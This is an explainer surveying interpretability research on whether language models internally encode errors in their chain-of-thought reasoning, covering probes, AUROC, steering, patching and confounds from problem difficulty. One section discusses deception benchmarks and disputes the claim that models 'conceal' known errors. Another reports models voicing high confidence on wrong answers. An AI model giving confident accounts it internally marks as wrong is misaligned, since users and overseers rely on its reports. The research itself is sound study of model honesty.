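# Why language models keep generating reasoning they internally represent as wrong

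## How a model writes reasoning and how researchers read its hidden states

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Given a problem, it usually writes out its working before the answer. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought, and they call a single attempt a *trace*. When a trace contains a mistake, the model often builds on it. The numbers the model computes internally as it writes can carry information that a step, or the whole solution, is wrong, and researchers can read some of that information with fairly simple tools. It is harder to explain why the model continues anyway, partly because it is difficult to say exactly what the tools have found.

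In an invented example, a model is asked how many pens Tom has left if he buys 3 packs of 4 and gives 2 away. The model writes "3 × 4 = 14", then "14 − 2 = 12". The right answer is 10. The subtraction is correct, but it starts from the wrong number. Suppose a researcher could tell from the model's internal numbers, right after the 14, that something had gone wrong. What would it mean to say that the model represents the first step as wrong, when it then uses its result in the second step?

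Current models seldom get 3 × 4 wrong, but the example represents errors deep inside a long proof or programming job, where mistakes still matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, listed "recovering from basic errors in longer workflows" among the things leading systems struggled with.

### One token at a time

Models read and write *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words, digits or symbols. To write the next token, the model takes in the whole context, meaning the problem plus whatever it has written so far. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer for a given token is a *hidden state*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the insides of neural networks, describe what each layer does to it as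 addition:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so the hidden state at "14" can contain information about the 3 and the 4. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a smaller network inside the layer, transforms each token's vector separately. Because layers add to the vector, information from an early layer can survive to the last one even if no later layer uses it.

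After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the next token and x_1 to x_{t−1} are all the tokens before it. A decoding procedure picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so choosing the most probable token at each step doesn't always produce the most probable answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inside-Out* that a model can generate a wrong answer even when it gives a correct one a higher total probability.

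Once "14" is in the context, every later probability depends on it. The model wrote the 14 itself, but it enters the next computation as context, just like the 3 and the 4 from the problem. A standard model also can't remove the 14. As Diab (2026) writes in *Reviser*, "a mistake can only be followed by more text". The model can still write "Wait, 3 × 4 is 12", but only as a continuation of the text, and that correction has to be selected over the ordinary next step, "14 − 2".

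Some models can revise tokens they have already written. Diffusion language models start from masked text and fill it in over several passes, and *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) describes how later passes can change tokens placed by earlier ones. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still treats writing from left to right as the dominant approach. Diab built small experimental models with a delete action. After training on examples of self-correction, the models deleted a token they had just repeated by mistake with probability 0.85 to 0.87, and a correct token with probability 0.01 to 0.04. But they rarely caught wrong tokens that were plausible, as a 14 in place of a 12 would be, so the delete action did little to correct that kind of error.

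Three stages of training shape the probabilities. Pretraining adjusts the network to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of the responses developers want. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, and training raises the probability of those that score well, for instance by reaching the right final answer. A *reasoning model* has been trained to write a long trace, often with checks and reversals, before it answers.

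### Reading a hidden state with a probe

A hidden state comes without labels. In the models of 3 to 8 billion parameters that Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, examined, it is a list of 2,048 to 4,096 numbers. To find out whether some property is in there, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that sees only the hidden state. The method goes back at least to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). For errors in reasoning, the usual linear probe is

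p(error | h) = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Take a toy hidden state with two entries, h = (2, 1), and a probe with w = (1.5, −1) and b = −1. The sum is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the probe puts the chance of an error at 73%.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) had a model write a trace for each of 100 mathematics problems, recorded the hidden state at the last token, and labelled it 1 if the trace had reached a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. They fitted the probe's parameters, w and b, to those labels at several layers without changing the language model, and kept the layer that worked best in cross-validation. They then scored the probe on 200 other problems. Testing on separate problems matters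 because a probe with thousands of weights can easily memorise a hundred examples.

Goel and colleagues used problems closer to the pens example. They generated 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps and replaced one worked step with a wrong one, such as a result too large by 1, an addition where the problem needed a multiplication, or a value ten times too big. They then recomputed the later steps from the wrong value. These are *injected errors*, which researchers place in the text, as opposed to a model's *own errors*, which it makes while generating. To check that the probe had not just learned particular problems, they put all versions of each problem in either the training set or the test set. They also trained it on four types of error and tested it on a fifth.

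A probe's success depends on which tokens it reads. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found the strongest signal at the tokens that carry the answer, so a probe that reads only the final full stop may miss much of it. Their probes also failed to transfer between tasks that require different skills, which is evidence against a single, universal "this is false" direction. As a safeguard, Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well as the real probe, the real probe's accuracy is weak evidence of what the hidden states encode.

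When a probe can tell wrong steps or traces from correct ones, the hidden states contain an *error signal*, whether or not the model uses it. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random wrong case above a random correct one. If two wrong traces score 0.9 and 0.4 and two correct traces score 0.6 and 0.1, there are four pairs of one wrong and one correct trace. The wrong trace scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Halving all four scores would leave the AUROC at 0.75 because only their order matters, but a detector that flags scores above 0.5 would then flag none of the traces.

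### Changing a hidden state

Probes only read. Two other methods interfere with the computation and watch what happens to the text.

Steering adds a direction v to a hidden state h during generation, giving h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength and a negative α reverses the direction. The direction can be a probe's weight vector w, and a negative α then tests whether the reasoning improves when the error signal shrinks.

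Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run into another, for example from a trace with "3 × 4 = 12" into one with "3 × 4 = 14", and then lets the model continue. If the output shifts towards that of the first run, the copied state held information that the later computation can use.

### Three claims to keep apart

Suppose a probe gives the "14" a high error score. That result invites three conclusions, and only the first of them follows more or less directly:

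- The error can be decoded from the hidden states.
- The model uses that information when it writes.
- The model could produce the right step.

Even decoding results need careful interpretation, because a probe learns whatever separates its labels. Yuan and colleagues labelled whole traces by their final answer, so a high score from their probe means that a trace resembles those that fail. It doesn't show that a particular step, such as a multiplication, is wrong. Goel and colleagues tested two targets separately. Their probe was almost perfect at detecting whether the context contained an error, but no better than chance at predicting whether that error would make the final answer wrong.

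The other worry is that a probe can do well just by recognising hard problems, if most models fail at them. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this by predicting one model's correctness from another model's hidden states for the same question. On factual questions where the two models differed in correctness, the model's own states had an advantage of about 5%. In mathematics they had none. This seriously limits claims of self-knowledge, but the probes read only the question, before the model had written anything, so the result does not settle what a hidden state contains after the model writes a wrong step. Yuan and colleagues addressed difficulty by sampling several traces per problem and comparing the correct ones with the wrong ones. In most of the models they compared, the wrong traces still tended to score higher.

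A probe alone cannot show whether the model *uses* the signal, because that is a causal question. Barez and colleagues stress that a hidden state can hold leftovers from earlier processing that later computation does not use. But when a probe is right and the model is wrong, the model has not necessarily discarded the information. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a small example in which a hidden state holds the right answer exactly, either 0 or 1, and the model uses it to compute a score for each option. Option 0 always scores 0. Option 1 scores −2 when the answer is 0 and −1 when the answer is 1. Option 0 therefore always wins, so the model errs whenever the answer is 1, while a probe on the hidden state is right every time. The scores still carry the same information, because option 1's score depends on the answer, but the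 difference is too small to change the choice.

Interventions give more direct evidence about causes, but they also have limits. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave a 1.4-billion-parameter model lists of paired items and asked it for one item's partner. Steering the model towards the partner that a probe had decoded corrected 174 of 271 errors, compared with 21 for a random change of the same size. This shows that the later layers can respond to that direction, but the unmodified model may never rely on it. A failed intervention is also ambiguous, because the model may hold a second copy of the information that researchers removed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns that patching can also create hidden states unlike any the model normally computes. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*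 that the choice of metric, or of how to corrupt the input, could change the conclusion.

The straightforward way to test whether the model could produce the right step is to let it try again. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, cut wrong traces at many points and sampled up to 16 fresh continuations from each. The share that reached a correct answer estimates how recoverable the trace was at that point. They counted a trace as lost once that share fell to 0.1 or below and stayed there. If fresh attempts at the pens problem nearly always gave 10, while continuations from "3 × 4 = 14" almost never did, then the trace would probably have succeeded without that error. Other wrong traces stay recoverable to the end, and some problems are beyond the model from the start. That last group was the largest among the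 hard mathematics problems in the study, and fewer than half of the wrong traces had ever been recoverable. An error signal in a trace that was never recoverable would not mean that the model could produce a better step.

The proportion depends heavily on the problems. On the more standard set that Yuan and colleagues used, a 3-billion-parameter model produced at least one correct trace in twelve attempts for 88% of problems, and a 7-billion-parameter model did so for 91%.

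A model can also recognise a right answer that it never produces. Gekhman and colleagues asked three models factual questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. For 9% of the questions, a probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it and the researchers had to add it to the list by hand. For reasoning, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites patching work by Mehrafarin and colleagues in which hidden states from a chain of thought recovered the correct answer even though the chain had ended in a wrong one.

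### What "knows" can mean here

Researchers in this field often write that a model "knows" its step is wrong. Gekhman and colleagues define the word more explicitly than most. For a given scoring method, they define a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the method ranks the correct one higher. The evidence on reasoning supports a similarly limited sense, in which a model "knows" that the 14 is wrong if a probe can pick out such steps on problems it was not trained on. The model need not be able to say that the step is wrong, and the signal the probe detects need not affect what the model writes next.

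Lying requires much more. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, uses a standard definition in which the speaker believes the statement is false and intends the listener to accept it as true. A high probe score on "14" doesn't establish either condition. Researchers dispute whether language models have beliefs at all. *The MASK Benchmark* cites mounting evidence that they do, in a meaningful sense, while *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that changes of context easily alter what a model appears to believe, and that models readily respond to a described situation by playing a role.

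Some terms in the literature imply more than the measurements show. Yuan and colleagues write that the model "conceals what it knows", and they define a "concealment gap" as the AUROC of a hidden-state probe minus that of a classifier that reads only the text. The gap measures how much better the hidden states predict failure than the text does. It does not measure intent, and a model with no access to its own error signal could show the same gap.

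## What hidden states reveal about a wrong step

Probes predict errors better than chance in most models tested, but researchers disagree about exactly what a high probe score indicates. It could indicate that the trace will end in a wrong answer, that the problem is hard, that something in the context is inconsistent with the rest, or that the step just written is false. "The model knows its step is wrong" would normally mean only the last of these, which has the least evidence.

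### Early results on factual questions

Earlier work on short answers had the same ambiguity. On a set of maths questions, Orgad and colleagues found that a probe on Llama 3 8B Instruct reached an AUROC of 0.95 at the token that carried the answer and 0.82 at the last token of the response. It also reached 0.72 at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything that could be wrong, so the probe must have been using information about the question, such as how likely the model was to get it right.

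A probe at the answer token can use more information. In another of their tests, the researchers sampled 30 answers to the same question and used such a probe to select one. Where the model had no clear preference for the right answer, this method beat the usual ways of picking an answer by 30 to 40 percentage points in some categories. Since all 30 answers were to the same question, the probe must have been detecting differences between them.

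Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, asked why a probe and a model's own output disagree. For two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they compared the probability each model gave to an answer with a linear probe's prediction. The probe's advantage in accuracy varied widely. For GPT-J, it was less than one percentage point on one set of yes-or-no questions, but on a set of true and false factual claims, the probe was right 71.0% of the time and the model's own output 50.4%.

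A model seems most clearly to represent one thing internally and write another when the probe is confident and right while the model is confident and wrong. Such cases were rare on two of the three datasets. They were more common on the third, but so were the probe's errors. In most disagreements, either the model or the probe was unsure, and the probe did better largely because its confidence matched its accuracy more closely.

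The probe also had an unfair advantage, since it had trained on labelled examples and the model had not. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on true question-and-answer pairs, its ordinary output beat the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 points on two of the datasets and lost by 1.7 on the other. Training on the task therefore probably explains some of the gap that had looked like knowledge the model failed to express.

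### Predicting that a trace will fail

Yuan and colleagues studied the same question in written reasoning. Their best-known result is for Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, where the probe predicted wrong final answers with an AUROC of 0.956 on problems it had not trained on. Sampling five answers and checking whether they agreed scored 0.823 and required generating five times as much text. Asking the model how confident it was scored 0.674, and using the probability of the generated text scored 0.676.

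AUROC on the same held-out problems was lower for other models, at 0.737 for the 7B model in the same family, 0.724 for the 1.5B model, 0.811 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.852 for a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

Yuan and colleagues also report scores above 0.9 for five of their nine models, but those scores come from cross-validation on the 100 training problems, and they used the same scores to choose the best layer. This can inflate the results. The 1.5B model, for example, scored 0.918 in cross-validation but 0.724 on new problems. Of the five, only the 3B model also scored above 0.9 on held-out problems. The other three have no held-out score, including the largest model (72B), which has the highest score in the study (0.977).

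The 72B figure is also odd because the model solved only 33% of the problems, about half the rate of the 14B model from the same family. Yuan and colleagues capped their traces at 512 tokens. If the cap cut off many of the larger model's traces, a probe at the last token could have learned to tell unfinished traces from finished ones, which is much easier than detecting bad reasoning. They don't report how many traces reached the limit.

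Yuan and colleagues' most striking claim is that the signal is there from the first step, "before any error appears in text". A probe that read only the first step scored 0.787 on 89 traces, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.634 to 0.840, so its true performance could be anywhere from modest to good. The paper reports that the first step captures 98% of full-trace performance, but the full-trace probe scored only 0.800 on the same traces, well below 0.956. They also didn't label where each trace first went wrong, so some of the first steps may already have contained the mistake.

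### Is the signal missing from the text?

Yuan and colleagues trained a classifier on the words of the first step to show that the text conceals what the hidden states contain. The classifier weighted each word by how often it occurs in that step and how rare it is elsewhere, and reached an AUROC of 0.59. They subtract this from 0.787 to get a concealment gap of about 0.20.

A classifier based on word frequencies can't do arithmetic. In one of the paper's examples, a farmer has 52 cows that each give 5 litres of milk a day, and the question asks how much they give in a week. The model correctly finds 260 litres a day, then multiplies by 30 instead of 7. The probe gave the trace an error score of 0.932, while the model rated its confidence at 5 out of 5. Anyone who reads the line can see the mistake, but the classifier misses it because 30 is an ordinary number in a maths problem. The gap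 between the probe and the classifier is therefore fairly weak evidence about hidden states, since it shows only that they contain more information than word frequencies do.

Subhnil and colleagues used a stronger text baseline, a classifier given eleven features of the trace, including how often it checked its work or backtracked and where the final answer appeared. On hard mathematics problems, the classifier predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.78 for a 4B reasoning model and 0.77 for an 8B one. The hidden-state probes reached 0.81 for both. The researchers had decided before evaluating the probes to count one as using information in the hidden states only if it beat the text classifier by 0.05, and neither did. Their models and problems differ from Yuan and colleagues', so the gaps between probe and text in the two studies are not directly comparable. Even this stronger classifier does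 not check calculations, and neither study compared its probe with a capable model that looks for mistakes in the same text, which would be the obvious test of whether the signal is hidden.

There is better evidence that models give readers little warning. In Yuan and colleagues' study, average stated confidence on a scale from 1 to 5 was 4.55 for wrong traces and 4.87 for correct ones. Ranking traces by stated confidence gave an AUROC of 0.674, so the ratings carry some information, but a user who sees a single 5 learns very little. Goel and colleagues found that their models' stated confidence collapsed to two extreme values, and that answers at both extremes were wrong about equally often. None of the four standard models in their study hedged in any of its 258 traces, even when the context contained an error that a probe could detect almost perfectly.

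### A hard problem or a failing attempt?

Difficulty is the most serious rival explanation for a high AUROC. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, sets out the reason in one equation. The pairs of wrong and correct attempts behind an AUROC can come from the same problem or from two different ones. If λ is the share of pairs from the same problem, then

pooled AUROC = λ × within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUROC

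An error score can reach a high AUROC without using anything the model wrote. Suppose a model solves an easy problem in 9 of 10 attempts and a hard one in 1 of 10, and every attempt at the hard problem scores 1 while every attempt at the easy problem scores 0. The 10 wrong and 10 correct attempts form 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the wrong attempt is at the hard problem and the correct one is at the easy problem, so the wrong attempt has the higher score, as it should. In 18, both attempts are at the same problem, and each tie counts as half. In the remaining pair, the correct attempt has the higher score. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, but the within-problem AUROC is 0.5 because all attempts at the same problem tie.

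When each problem has only one attempt, λ is zero and the whole score comes from comparing attempts at different problems. Yuan and colleagues' main evaluation has this form, so the 0.956 score cannot by itself show whether the hidden states reveal a failing attempt or a hard problem.

The effect is large in practice. On 192,000 attempts by DeepSeek-R1, Bulut found that a measure of problem difficulty that ignores the trace predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.873. Bulut also rebuilt a published probe that reads the beginning of a trace. After four tokens, it scored 0.849 across problems but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem, and the same-problem score was indistinguishable from chance at all ten positions tested. A probe trained on differences between attempts at the same problem showed only a small effect, concentrated in three problems.

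These results concern the start of a trace. Bulut leaves open whether hidden states carry more information about an attempt once the model has written intermediate answers, or in larger models. In a separate test on two small models, adding fifteen summaries of the first 512 tokens to a difficulty baseline raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. The interval for that gain is −0.05 to +0.17, so a moderate effect is still possible.

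As a check, Yuan and colleagues compared correct and wrong traces on the same problem, using five traces for each of 50 problems. They report the difference in probe scores as Cohen's d, which is the gap between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

| Model | Held-out AUROC across problems | Problems with both outcomes | d within problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.956 | 18 | 0.55 |
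| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.737 | 13 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | not reported | 18 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.811 | 24 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.852 | 14 | −0.30 |

The paper's text gives a range of 0.55 to 0.83. The 14B model falls far below that range, and no model in the table reaches the top of it. The difference for the reasoning model has the wrong sign, but with 14 problems, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

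If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a d of 0.55 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, and a d of 0.13 to about 0.54. The AUROC of the 3B model's probe would then drop from 0.956 across problems to about 0.65 within them. The probe probably does pick up something about the attempt, but much less than 0.956 suggests. This fits their finding that choosing the lowest-scoring of several traces was hardly better than choosing one at random.

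The scores also change over a trace in different ways between models. In the 3B model, the gap between wrong and correct traces is widest at the first step, at 0.41, as we would expect if the scores measured problem difficulty. In the 7B model, the gap grows from 0.11 to 0.38 over the trace, which difficulty alone doesn't explain, because the problem stays the same throughout.

Other studies also find that some of the signal remains after they control for difficulty. When Subhnil and colleagues removed the influence of trace length, difficulty, the source of the problem and two features of the answer, their probe's AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.73 for the 4B model and 0.72 for the 8B model. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass each token through the same layers several times. Across questions, hidden states added about 0.05 to the AUROC of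 a baseline that already included features of the question. The study also used pairs of attempts at the same question, one correct and one incorrect, each read before the model had stated its final answer. The baseline picked the correct attempt 52% of the time, and adding the hidden states raised that to 69%.

But even comparing answers to the same question can be misleading. In 78% of the pairs in a second set, the result appeared later in the correct answer than in the incorrect one. A probe that measured only how close the model was to finishing would therefore score well without any information about errors.

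### An error somewhere in the context

Goel and colleagues controlled for problem difficulty by using a clean and a corrupted version of every problem. They read the hidden states as the model was about to write the step after the injected error. The probe detected the corruption with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants, with a high of 0.997.

These are the cleanest detection figures in the literature, but some of the signal probably comes from surface features of the prompt. When Goel and colleagues averaged the vectors over the whole prompt, the probe reached about 0.91 at layer 0, before the network had processed anything. The average at that layer contains little more than which tokens occur in the prompt. The corrupted versions contain different digits, units and lengths, and these differences alone seem to be enough to identify many of them. Goel and colleagues conclude that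 the signal comes from computation because a probe on the last token scores exactly 0.5 at layer 0. But the last token is the same in both versions of a problem, so its layer-0 vector can't differ.

Their strongest reply is the test on unfamiliar types of error. A probe trained without examples of results that were too large by 1 still detected them with an AUROC between 0.916 and 0.992, depending on the model. Such errors leave few visible signs in the text. But they ran this test only at the best layer, so it is unclear how much of this transfer a probe could have achieved from the tokens alone.

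The same probe scored between 0.47 and 0.53 when Goel and colleagues used it to predict which injected errors would make the final answer wrong. Using the probe's highest score across the steps, or the share of steps above a threshold, did not help.

This result need not contradict that of Yuan and colleagues, because the two probes had different jobs. Goel and colleagues trained theirs to separate clean contexts from corrupted ones. If it gives every corrupted context a score near 1, its scores can't rank those contexts by what happens next. A probe trained on the outcome itself might do better, but they did not test one. They also had few harmful errors to learn from, because an error counted as harmful only if the model solved the clean version and failed the corrupted one, and the models solved just 23% to 31% of the clean problems. The result shows that detecting an error is different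 from predicting its consequences, but the hidden states may still contain information about those consequences.

The probe may be detecting a clash with the surrounding text rather than falsehood. "3 × 4 = 14", for example, is false but also clashes with the numbers next to it. *PAIR* (2026) separates the two in AI agents that use tools over several turns. It compares possible next turns in conversations that already contain an error. Some of these turns fit with the error and others repair it, so the correct turns are the ones that clash with the earlier text. Probes on hidden states did worse when the earlier conversation contained errors, while probes on attention patterns, which record what earlier text the model draws on, still tended to rank the repairs as correct.

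The same problem could arise in the pens example. After "3 × 4 = 14", the step "14 − 2 = 12" is consistent with the trace, while "Wait, 3 × 4 is 12" contradicts it. A probe that had learned to detect contradictions with earlier steps could therefore flag the correction and miss the step that builds on the error.

### Probes for a single step

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) come closest to reading the error in a particular calculation. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, sums such as 327 + 471 and took the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model writes its result. One probe predicted the hundreds digit the model was about to write, and another predicted the correct hundreds digit. In the last layers, both were right more than 90% of the time on a dataset where the model got half the sums wrong.

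If the two probes predict different digits, the model is probably about to make a mistake. Detectors based on this comparison, or trained directly on whether the model was right, mostly exceeded 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The comparison has an advantage over a plain error score because it requires each probe to predict a digit, while an error score could do well just by detecting which sums are hard for the model.

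The probe might read 327 and 471 from the hidden state and add them itself, in which case the correct answer would be in the probe and not in the model. Sun and colleagues tested this by decoding the digits of the two numbers at layer 5, which succeeded between 88% and 100% of the time. If a probe needed only those digits, it should have found the correct sum at layer 5 as well, but it succeeded only in much later layers. The probe is therefore unlikely to be doing the whole addition. It may still be finishing a calculation that the model has partly done, and Sun and colleagues prefer to say that it refines "partial, noisy information about the result".

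They then tested error detection on 685 steps from word problems that need only addition, with each calculation written as an equation. Detection fell to between 80% and 90%. Detectors trained only on bare sums still reached about 85%, so they can't have relied on the wording of the problems.

Sun and colleagues tested addition and some subtraction, but not multiplication or division, and most of their results cover only one small model and one digit. Their label also covers only the calculation, so a step counts as right even if the model correctly adds two numbers that it should have multiplied.

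Broader tests use solutions in which annotators have marked the first wrong step. In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) ran such solutions through three models and scored every step. On ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical reasoning, a linear probe distinguished wrong steps from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.678 and found the first error with 24.4% accuracy. A more complex detector, which reads the hidden states of the whole solution in sequence, raised these figures to 0.750 and 34.4%. But a simple threshold on the model's uncertainty about its next token found the first error with 46.3% accuracy.

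On another mathematical benchmark, PRM800K, the same detector reached 0.998 and 92.9%. Such a large difference between two sets of maths solutions suggests that the detector learned features of the dataset, as do its results on unfamiliar data. When Alvarez and Baheri trained it on one language model's hidden states and tested it on another's, the AUROC ranged from 0.334 to 0.585. They also counted every step after the first error as wrong, so a detector can raise its score just by telling late steps from early ones.

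A third version of their method did much better on ProcessBench, at 0.910 and 68.7%, and transferred between models. But it needs the correct labels for the solution it is scoring, because it averages the hidden states of the correct steps and measures how far each step lies from that average. A step that went into the average is bound to be somewhat closer to it than one that didn't, so part of the score may come from the labels. Alvarez and Baheri treat this version as an upper limit on the signal, not a usable detector.

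Subhnil and colleagues looked for a different step, the one after which the model could no longer recover. This may not be the first false step, since a model can correct an early mistake and then fail because of a sign error much later. It can also reach the right answer despite a flawed step. They located the point by sampling new continuations along each trace, as the previous section described, and then asked whether a probe could find it without the sampling.

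Probes trained on hidden states mostly could not locate the wrong step better than a rule that looks only at the trace's length and guesses a late step. That rule was the baseline because wrong steps typically come 70% to 75% of the way through a trace. In the 4B model, the rule's guess was within two steps of the correct location in 46.9% of cases. A probe trained specifically for the task managed 46.3% and did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. Averaging several of these probes gave a gain of 2.6 percentage points under one of two training settings and no clear gain under the other.

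The probe that predicts final answers was least useful on traces that a single step had ruined. In the 8B model, it gave 81% of these traces a better-than-even chance of being correct, compared with 47% of the wrong traces that stayed recoverable to the end. A differently trained probe on the same hidden states rated the ruined traces as worse than the recoverable ones. The gap is therefore at least partly due to the probe, and doesn't establish that hidden states after a fatal step are more like those of correct reasoning.

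This is a negative result about particular probes, and it has technical weaknesses. Subhnil and colleagues read one token position per step, although a step could be hundreds of tokens long, and in about half the traces the position meant for the final step fell in an earlier one. Their labels come from only 4 to 16 continuations per point, so they are very noisy. They did find a faint positive sign in the 8B model, where the predicted chance of success was lower at the fatal step than at steps in similar positions, but they found no such difference in the 4B model.

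### Errors a model makes every time

A probe can only separate wrong answers from right ones if the model processes them differently, and for some errors the difference seems to be small. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied self-consistent errors on factual questions. They call an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 random samples all agree with it.

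They trained separate probes on self-consistent errors and on errors that varied between samples, with the same number of examples for each. Across four models and two datasets, the AUROC was 0.86 to 0.96 for varying errors and 0.75 to 0.86 for self-consistent ones, which were harder to detect in every comparison. Orgad and colleagues had found a similar gap. Their probes' AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for recognising questions on which a model gives many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which it keeps giving the same wrong one.

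The hidden-state signal weakens, but doesn't disappear, on self-consistent errors, where the model gives the same wrong answer across samples. A warning would be most useful here, because methods that look for disagreement between samples fail completely on these errors. Tan and colleagues found that errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

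The weakness suggests that part of what probes detect is uncertainty. If a model is uncertain between 12 and 14, its hidden states may show the conflict whichever one it writes, but if it has learned that 3 × 4 is 14, they may look much like those for any other calculation. The same may be true of a model that consistently misapplies a theorem, though this is an extrapolation, because Tan and colleagues studied facts rather than reasoning steps.

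A probe on Qwen2.5-7B's own hidden states detected its self-consistent errors on science questions with an AUROC of 0.825. Probes on the hidden states of other models reading the same answers had AUROCs of 0.813 for Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller model, and 0.874 for Llama 3.1 70B, a larger one. Qwen's own states were therefore barely better for detecting its errors than the smaller model's, and worse than the larger model's. This matches the finding by Ashuach and colleagues that a model's own states are little or no better than another model's for predicting whether it will be right.

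### What would count as evidence about one step

A convincing test would use the model's own errors and label each step by checking that step instead of the final answer. It would also hold the problem and the earlier text fixed, so that neither difficulty nor an earlier mistake could explain a difference in the hidden states. In the pens problem, researchers could stop the model at "3 × 4 =", sample many continuations, and compare the hidden states after a 12 with those after a 14.

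A probe could still identify the wrong step from the number alone. If 14 is always wrong in the data, the probe only has to recognise the token, so the test would need other problems in which 14 is right, such as 2 × 7. The probe should also predict errors better than the probability the model gave to the number it wrote. If the model gave 14 a probability of 5%, its output already favoured another result. A probe that merely recovers this has detected uncertainty about which number to write, not a judgement that the number is wrong.

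Testing whether a probe detects falsehood or inconsistency requires steps that have only one of the two. Suppose a problem describes 3 packs of 4, but the trace miscopies it as 3 packs of 5. The step "3 × 5 = 15" is then wrong for the problem but consistent with the trace, while "3 × 4 = 12" is right for the problem but contradicts the previous line. A probe for errors in the solution should flag the 15, and one that flags the 12 is measuring agreement with the recent text. The score should also rise at the false step, because a score that was already high is little evidence about that step in particular.

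Researchers should also give the same text to another model and probe its hidden states. If that probe does equally well, any capable model can detect the error from the text, and the result is no evidence of self-knowledge. The original model could still represent the step as wrong, which raises the question of why it carries on. Timing also matters, because information present at the equals sign, where Sun and colleagues placed their probes, could in principle change the digit the model is about to write. If the information appears only after the 14, it can affect only what the model writes next.

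## How a wrong token is chosen before the error is recognised

A model may write a wrong token because the computation that would expose the mistake happens only after the token is in the context. If so, the model has no error signal to override when it picks the token. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue this in *Physics of Language Models*, using models trained from scratch on artificial school mathematics problems, where a program can check every step.

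### Naming a quantity too early

Each problem describes a set of linked quantities, such as the number of film studios at a school or backpacks in each studio. It gives some of them directly, and the rest depend on other quantities. The arithmetic is deliberately easy, so that failures come from the reasoning. Every step of a solution has the form "Define A as x; so x = …". In one problem, the number of film studios is the sum of two other quantities, 17 and 13, so a correct solution works out both first.

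The most common mistake is to name a quantity before working out everything it depends on. If the model opens with "Define Central High's Film Studio as", it has nothing to add up yet, and it can't delete the sentence. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also make this kind of mistake on these problems. In the pens problem, the equivalent would be opening with "Pens left =" before working out how many pens Tom bought.

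Ye and colleagues explain the mistake by what the model is computing at each moment. At the end of the previous sentence, the model has to pick one name out of many, and it may wrongly represent A as ready to compute. After it writes "Define A as", it has to write A's value. Attention then gathers the quantities that A depends on, and the hidden state can show that one of them is missing, but the name is already in the text.

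The evidence comes from a probe that predicts, right after "Define A as", whether A can be computed next. The probe was right 99% of the time across all quantities, even on the longest problems. When the model made its first mistake in a solution, the probe classed the quantity as not yet computable about 60% of the time. The model had trained only on correct solutions, so its training data contained no premature definitions.

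A probe that is right 99% of the time rarely classes a ready quantity as not ready, unless ready quantities are very rare in the test. After real mistakes, the probe classes the quantity as not ready 60% of the time, which is far more often than false alarms would explain. The rate is still well below 99%, probably because the mistakes are the cases in which the model kept track of readiness worst. The 99% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a model represents its own mistakes.

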